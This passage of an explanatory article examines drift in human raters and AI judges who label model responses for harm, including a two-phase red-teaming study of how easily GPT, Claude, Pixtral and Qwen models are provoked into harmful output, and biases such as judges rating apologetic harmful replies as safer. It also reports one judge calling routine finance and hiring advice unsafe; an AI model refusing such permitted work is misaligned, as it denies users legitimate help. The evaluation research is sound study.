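where *P* is the probability that rater *j* flags item *i* in period *t*, *θ* is how harmful the item is, and *α* is how much evidence the rater needs. In the example, the rise from 25% to 60% on borderline responses means that *α* fell by 1.5.

An auditor can test this model on responses that raters used to flag rarely. A fall in *α* applies to every item, so if raters used to flag certain responses 2% of the time, they should now flag them about 8% of the time. If that rate hasn't risen, the raters' concept has changed only for some kinds of response, and a single severity score describes it badly.

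Like any other method of detecting a shared trend, the model needs some items that appear in both periods. Keeping the same raters isn't enough, because their severity may have changed.

### A study with two panels

Ford and colleagues' study is an example of rating without shared items. In its first phase, 17 people rated responses from four models. In the second, 12 people rated responses from the models' successors. One analysis in the paper includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody took part in both phases. Both phases used the same 726 prompts and five-point scale, but the responses in the second were new, and the paper doesn't report anyone rating the old ones again.

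The researchers concluded that the GPT and Claude models had become easier to provoke into harmful responses, while the Pixtral and Qwen models had improved slightly. They counted an attack as successful if the response was harmful at all. The table, calculated from their published ratings, also shows a stricter count.

| Models | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated at least moderately harmful |
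|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

Whether harm rose or fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 depends on whether mildly harmful responses count as harmful. The whole increase comes from "mildly harmful" ratings, which rose from 4% to 14%, while more serious ratings became less common. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful. If the second panel was slightly more willing to call a response mildly harmful, GPT-5 could be rated worse than GPT-4o even if its responses were no more harmful.

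A uniformly stricter second panel can't explain all of the changes, though, because it would raise the estimates for every model by the same amount. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, the harmfulness of GPT's responses to prompts with images rose by 1.43, while Pixtral's fell by 0.79. The difference between these changes, 2.2, would be the same however strict the second panel was. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT got worse relative to Pixtral on these prompts than that GPT got worse in absolute terms.

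The statistical model partly allows for the change of panel by estimating each rater's severity and treating the raters in both phases as a random sample from one population. The standard error is about 0.24 for comparisons between phases and about 0.06 for comparisons within the first phase. Chance differences between groups of 17 and 12 people would produce most of this extra uncertainty. GPT's rise of 1.43 is about six times the larger standard error, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

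But the statistical model can't correct for anything that affected a whole panel, such as different training or a change in public standards between the phases. It also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict at every point on the scale, and the panels may have used the scale differently. Across all the language models, "mildly harmful" rose from 6.4% of ratings to 10.8%, and "extremely harmful" fell from 10.6% to 6.3%. This may be because newer language models give milder answers, or because the second panel was reluctant to use the top grade.

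If all 12 people in the second panel had also rated 200 of the old responses, mixed in with the new ones, the researchers could have measured how the panels differed on identical responses. This would have added only 2,400 ratings, or about 7% more work. The researchers still couldn't have said whether any individual had drifted, because nobody worked in both phases.

### What a project needs to record

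Many datasets leave out the information that these tests require. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that most datasets include only one combined label per item. Some give the share of raters who chose each label, and a few give each rater's labels, sometimes with details about the rater's background. They ask projects to publish individual labels and to document how they recruited raters and assigned items to them. That would help auditors study disagreement, but to detect drift, auditors also need to know when and in what order each rater labeled the items.

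| Record | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater that never changes | Separate a change in raters from a change of staff |
| The time of every label | Compare periods and find sudden jumps |
| The order of items in each session | Look for fatigue, carry-over and the effect of a changing mix |
| The version of the guidelines and the screen layout | Separate drift from a change in the task |
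| The source of each item, including the model version | Compare similar items across periods |
| Both labels of every repeated item | Measure noise and the direction of any change |

Projects should record the guideline version with each label, because guidelines can change during data collection. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, collected labels for 4,668 tweets in pilot rounds. They revised the guidelines after finding that workers had labeled many pornographic tweets hateful and had sometimes failed to mark both the hateful language and its target. They released all the labels but analyzed only the 4,999 tweets labeled under the final design. If someone merged the two sets without noting which guidelines applied, a later auditor could easily mistake the effect of the new guidelines for raters growing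 more lenient.

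## What reduces drift, and do AI judges avoid it?

These records help a project detect drift, but preventing it requires changing the work itself. Warnings and payment for consistency didn't stop people's boundary from shifting in the dot experiments. More promising remedies change what raters see, how they answer or how the project combines their labels. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from experiments on the causes of drift, which is weaker evidence than a trial with harm raters would be. Some developers use language models to do the rating instead, but these have problems too.

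### Changing the order and the mix

The easiest remedy is to show each rater the items in a different random order, so that the effects of fatigue and carry-over mostly cancel when the project combines the labels. Random order can't remove a shift that affects the whole stream of items, such as one caused by harmful items becoming rare.

Some items can still come late too often by chance. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) recommend that AI judges use a Williams square, a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other item equally often. The design dates from 1949 and would work for people too. However, 30 items need 30 orders, and few projects collect 30 labels per item.

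Keeping the share of harmful items constant addresses drift caused by changes in prevalence. In the experiments with dots, faces and research proposals, the groups that saw a stable mix kept roughly the same boundary. As the model improves and produces fewer harmful responses, a project has to add more of them to maintain the share. If 4 of every 100 responses are harmful, it has to add 20 harmful ones to bring the share to 20%, and 44 to bring it to a third. Even at 20%, raters do 20% more work and read six times as much harmful text.

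Adding a few very severe items might have the same effect with less work. Albrecht and Spektor describe experiments by David Levari that widened the range of a category as its members became rarer, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. People then expanded the category less or not at all, as range–frequency theory predicts. But someone has to read the severe items, and if they are too severe, everything else will look mild and raters may become too lenient.

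### Examples, corrections and breaks

Reference examples that stay on the screen give raters something to compare new items with besides their memory of recent decisions. In the exemplar model, examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful help more than obvious ones. In the earlier calculation, labeling an item at severity 6 harmful raised the chance of flagging an item at 5 from 0.50 to 0.77. If the screen also shows a harmless example at 4.5 and a harmful one at 5.5, and both count like remembered cases, the chance rises only to 0.60. With a plainly harmless example at 1 and a plainly harmful one at 9, it still rises to 0.76.

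Borderline examples should therefore steady raters much more than obvious ones, but experts first have to agree on how to label them. Raters may also copy irrelevant features of the examples, or ignore the examples. In Beck and colleagues' tweet data, labels declined over 50 tweets even though raters could reopen the definitions at any time.

When most items are harmless, nearly all corrections concern false alarms, so they can push a rater's criterion too far the other way. A project could instead correct raters on a separate practice set in which half the items are harmful. A rater with a well-placed criterion would then receive corrections for missed harm and false alarms equally often. The practice would probably have to continue throughout the project. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which adults and children learned consistent boundaries between emotions, then shifted them dramatically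 when the corrections stopped and the mix of emotions changed.

Shorter sessions and breaks address fatigue. The trainee radiologists' partial recovery around midday hints that breaks help, but what people do during a break may matter too. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies with different results. Videos of landscapes and baby animals improved the mood of people labeling footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating racist and sexist text. Mood is also an indirect measure, since a rater can feel better without returning to their earlier standard. Very short sessions have a drawback too. Raters may need to warm up each time, since carry-over between translations was strongest in the first third of a set.

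A project could also send work elsewhere when a rater's accuracy falls. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* trains a system to decide whether a person or a model should label each item, based partly on whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system was more accurate than one that didn't account for changes in the person. But the people were simulated, and for hate speech the researchers invented the pattern of drift. The system also needs feedback on whether recent answers were right, which is difficult to provide when the items are borderline.

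### Softening the text

If disturbing language wears raters down, hiding it might protect them and their labels. Park and colleagues tested this with 80 people in South Korea, who acted as moderators for a fictional news site. Each person rated the severity of 100 comments, half of them hateful, and decided which to delete. One group saw the original comments. For the others, the software hid the target of the comment, replaced offensive words with milder ones, or did both and let people click to see the original.

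The table gives the average for each group of 20. The figures for normal comments are a rough calculation from the published accuracy scores.

| Version of the comments | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Normal comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 18 |
| Words softened | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 26 |
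| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 25 |

All three changes lowered the severity ratings, but none reduced fatigue or improved mood compared with the original text. On a mood scale from −24 to 24, the scores of people who read the original comments fell from 12 to 2 in about 18 minutes, and the other groups' scores fell by similar amounts. Still, three-quarters of the people who saw softened words said the softening had protected their well-being. Softening may have benefits that wouldn't show up in a single session, such as keeping moderators from absorbing the views they read, which several people mentioned in interviews.

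The lower severity ratings didn't clearly make people more lenient. The group that could reveal the originals deleted the most comments of both kinds, as though it had lowered its threshold for deletion. This resembles the split between severity ratings and deletions that Munzert and colleagues found. However, the groups' differences in how many hateful comments they deleted were small and could be due to chance.

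Introducing such a tool halfway through a project would itself cause drift. Severity ratings would drop by about a third of a point even though the content stayed the same, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had become safer. Before switching, the project should have raters score some of the same items with and without the tool.

### Changing the question or the arithmetic

Asking raters which of two responses is more harmful cancels out a uniform change in strictness, but not a change in how they weigh different harms. It also can't show where "harmful" begins, and a safety classifier needs that threshold. As a compromise, raters could compare each response with a fixed reference response that experts have placed at the boundary. This produces a yes/no label and lets raters see the standard as they work, but a single reference response can't represent every kind of harm.

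Statistical correction leaves the raters alone and adjusts their labels afterward. Li and Ding propose a model for AI judges that could also describe a harm rater. In its simplest form, adapted to harm labels, it is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sigma(\theta + \beta\,y + \gamma\,f + u)$$

where *θ* is how harmful the item is, *y* is 1 if the rater flagged the previous item and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 for the first item in a session and 0 for the rest, and *u* is how ready the rater is to flag items in that session. Fitting the model to many sessions in random order separates the harm of the items from the other influences.

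This matters most when a project compares two groups of items. Suppose an old model's two responses both have a *θ* of 0, and a new model's have −2 and 2, so both groups average 0. If nothing else affects the rater, they flag half of each group on average. If the session lowers every total by 1, they flag 27% of the old model's responses and 39% of the new model's, although the groups' average harm is still equal. Random order doesn't fix this, and more labels only make the false difference look more certain.

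The correction works on groups of items and can't identify which individual labels are wrong. Like a Rasch model, it also needs some items shared between two periods to compare them.

### Judges without a session

A language model that judges each response in a separate prompt doesn't get tired and can't compare a response with the one before. If developers save a copy of the model's weights, they can apply the same model years later. Its verdicts can still vary slightly between runs, but this is noise rather than drift. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) ran 11 judges twice on the same pairs of responses with random sampling turned off, and up to 5.7% of a judge's verdicts changed.

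Developers often give up this advantage to save money, putting many items in one prompt so that they don't have to repeat the instructions for each one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how this affects the verdicts. Five fairly small language models judged 2,000 social media comments for harm in random batches of 25. When the researchers shuffled the comments into new batches, between 13% and 16% of each model's decisions changed. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, altered at most 6.5%. Four larger models were only somewhat steadier, changing 8% to 15% of their harm decisions.

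Some models' criterion for harm also shifted. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches. It ranked comments by harm about equally well both ways, so a standard accuracy check could easily miss the change.

Small influences can flip many decisions because so many comments lie near the boundary. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, when half the items lie above the boundary, the rest of the batch flips 4.5% of a judge's decisions if it accounts for only 1% of the variation in the judge's scores, and 14% if it accounts for 10%.

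Xie and Alanwar edited the prompt and the judge's answers partway through a batch, and traced the influence to both the other items' texts and the judge's own earlier verdicts. In the harm and grading tasks, replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26% of decisions on a target item. Replacing the earlier verdicts while keeping the texts changed 7% to 23%. The judge's earlier answers therefore affect its later ones, as Lyu and colleagues suspect happens with people.

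Li and Ding found that three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were less likely to accept a research proposal after accepting the previous one, a pattern similar to that of workers who alternated their answers. Each model accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

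The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others, although every batch contained the same proposals. By a rough calculation, a proposal with a 50% chance of passing GPT-5.4-mini in an average batch would have a 25% chance in a batch where the model was one standard deviation stricter.

Other shortcuts can also shift an AI judge's scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that asking about several criteria at once made a small judge more permissive, while a larger judge changed less. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that when a judge reviews a revised response, the earlier version's score may still be in the prompt and influence the new score.

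Majority voting removed fewer than half of the disagreements between batches when the five small models judged each batch in nine different orders, and it cost nine times as much. Judging one item per prompt is more reliable. It can cost little more than batching, because many providers charge much less for instructions they have recently processed.

### Do AI judges widen a rare category?

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple learning system would behave like the people in the dot experiments. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes items in sequence and keeps a short memory of earlier ones, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories divided at about 0.5. Both categories were equally common in the first 500 training examples, but 90% of the next 500 numbers came from the lower half.

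The researchers then tested the network on a sequence dominated by low numbers. It correctly classified essentially all members of the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. People without feedback instead put more borderline items in the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence isn't enough to produce the effect seen in people.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network learned from correct answers and the people in the original dot experiments were never given any. People who do get feedback also favor the common category.

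The published figures also raise doubts that the network's boundary moved at all. The researchers seem to have assigned categories by a probability curve, so some numbers just below 0.5 belonged to the rare upper category. Because so many numbers were in the lower half, these cases would make up about 40% of that category. A network with its boundary fixed at 0.5 would miss all of them and recognize the other 60% or so, which is almost exactly the reported result.

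This network is also far simpler than a modern language model, and Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. Xie and Alanwar's main experiment can't settle the question, because they assigned comments to batches at random, so the share of harmful ones varied only by chance. In one edit, they lowered all the judge's earlier verdicts by one level, as though the batch had been milder. This changed 8% to 54% of decisions in the harm and grading tasks, but these figures include changes in both directions. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 labeled violent speech less often in larger batches.

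A developer can test for a prevalence effect much more easily in a language model than in people. The developer can put the same borderline response in one prompt with 24 mild responses and in another with 24 severe ones, and no memory of the first prompt will carry over to the second.

### New versions and new prompts

An AI judge that is consistent from item to item can still change abruptly when a new version replaces it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that AI reviewers' verdicts on research papers changed between versions of a model, and also when the researchers varied the prompt and the software around the model. New versions arrive often. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026.

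Providers may also update or retire a model without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example. In May 2026, all eight runs of an experiment showed a link between GPT-4o's judgments and the behavior of the AI agent it was evaluating. In June, eight runs with the same model name and procedure showed none. The researchers infer an unannounced update, but a result of exactly zero in every run could also mean that something else in the experiment had failed.

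The judge's prompt is easier to control. Li made a judge stricter by describing it in the prompt as exacting and skeptical and adding a harsher rule for close calls, while keeping the same model and scale. A project should record the judge's prompt as carefully as it records guidelines for people. Changes to either are easy to date, whereas a human rater may drift a little every day.

### Steady but wrong

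An AI judge can apply the same mistaken standard to every response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took harmful and harmless responses and changed them only by adding an apology to the beginning. One edited response apologized for being unable to help, then provided the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Judges comparing each response with its apologetic copy should have rated them a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the copy safer. Most of the other judges also favored the copy, though one favored the version without the apology.

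In a more realistic test, the judges compared different models' responses. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Longer wording had little effect, and any effect was mostly negative. The order of the two responses mattered more, shifting win rates by up to 29 points. A panel of three judges with different biases was more robust, but apologies and order still influenced it. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

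This kind of bias can look like drift. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse without apologizing, such a judge may rate the chatbot as less safe than before, even though it refuses just as often.

AI judges can also keep applying an old standard after being given a new one. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They also performed about as well with no definition as with the usual one, so they were probably relying on what they had learned in training.

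The judges seem able to apply the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues had them sort the same prompts into "1" and "2," with the same definitions but no mention of safety, the judges followed the changes more than twice as well. Developers may have intended some of the resistance, so that a user can't switch off a safety judge by redefining a word. But a project that revises its guidelines can't assume that its AI judge will follow the new version.

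The choice of judge matters most for less obvious kinds of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge responses to English requests about violence and other serious harms, and to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. Krippendorff's alpha for their safety judgments was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second. The judges still gave the same answer 74% of the time in the second group, because most of them called nearly everything safe.

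Much of this disagreement may come from one judge's policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That standard is coherent, as were those of the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies. If a company switched from one of the other judges to Haiku, its reported rate of unsafe advice would jump even if its product hadn't changed.

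Consistency doesn't guarantee quality either, because a judge that always gives the same answer can't distinguish a good response from a bad one. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, gave every response in the second group the same safety verdict in all six languages.

### How judges inherit drift from people

Developers often train AI judges on human labels, so the judges learn whatever standards those labels reflect. Kern and colleagues saw this with labels collected with different screen layouts, and labels collected in different months could have the same effect.

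Training a judge on raters' labels can even exaggerate their drift. Suppose 1,000 responses include 100 harmful, 200 borderline and 700 harmless ones, and a judge recognizes the borderline responses but can't predict which of them raters will flag. In January, raters flag 25% of the borderline responses, so a judge trained on January's labels agrees with raters most often by calling them all harmless. By June, raters flag 60% of them, so a judge trained on June's labels agrees most often by calling them all harmful. The raters' overall flag rate rises from 15% to 22%, while the judge's rises from 10% to 30%. A judge that gives a probability instead of a yes/no verdict could avoid this exaggeration, but it would still learn the change in the raters' standard.

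Validation can spread drift in the same way. In this example, the judge trained in January agrees with January's raters on 95% of responses and with June's on 88%. The raters changed, but a developer could easily conclude that the judge had become worse and retrain it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* advises checking each new version of a judge against current human decisions. This is sensible while the human standard is steady, but if the standard is drifting, it passes the raters' latest drift on to the judge.

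High agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge uses the right evidence. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A judge that looked only for apologies would agree with people on many of these responses, but would fail on a new chatbot that didn't apologize.

A developer with no labels of its own still inherits someone else's standard. Alloula and colleagues argue that people who write a custom safety policy for an AI judge may be applying the policy of the company that trained it. The judge could also reproduce any drift among that company's raters, and the developer would have no record of when those raters labeled the data.
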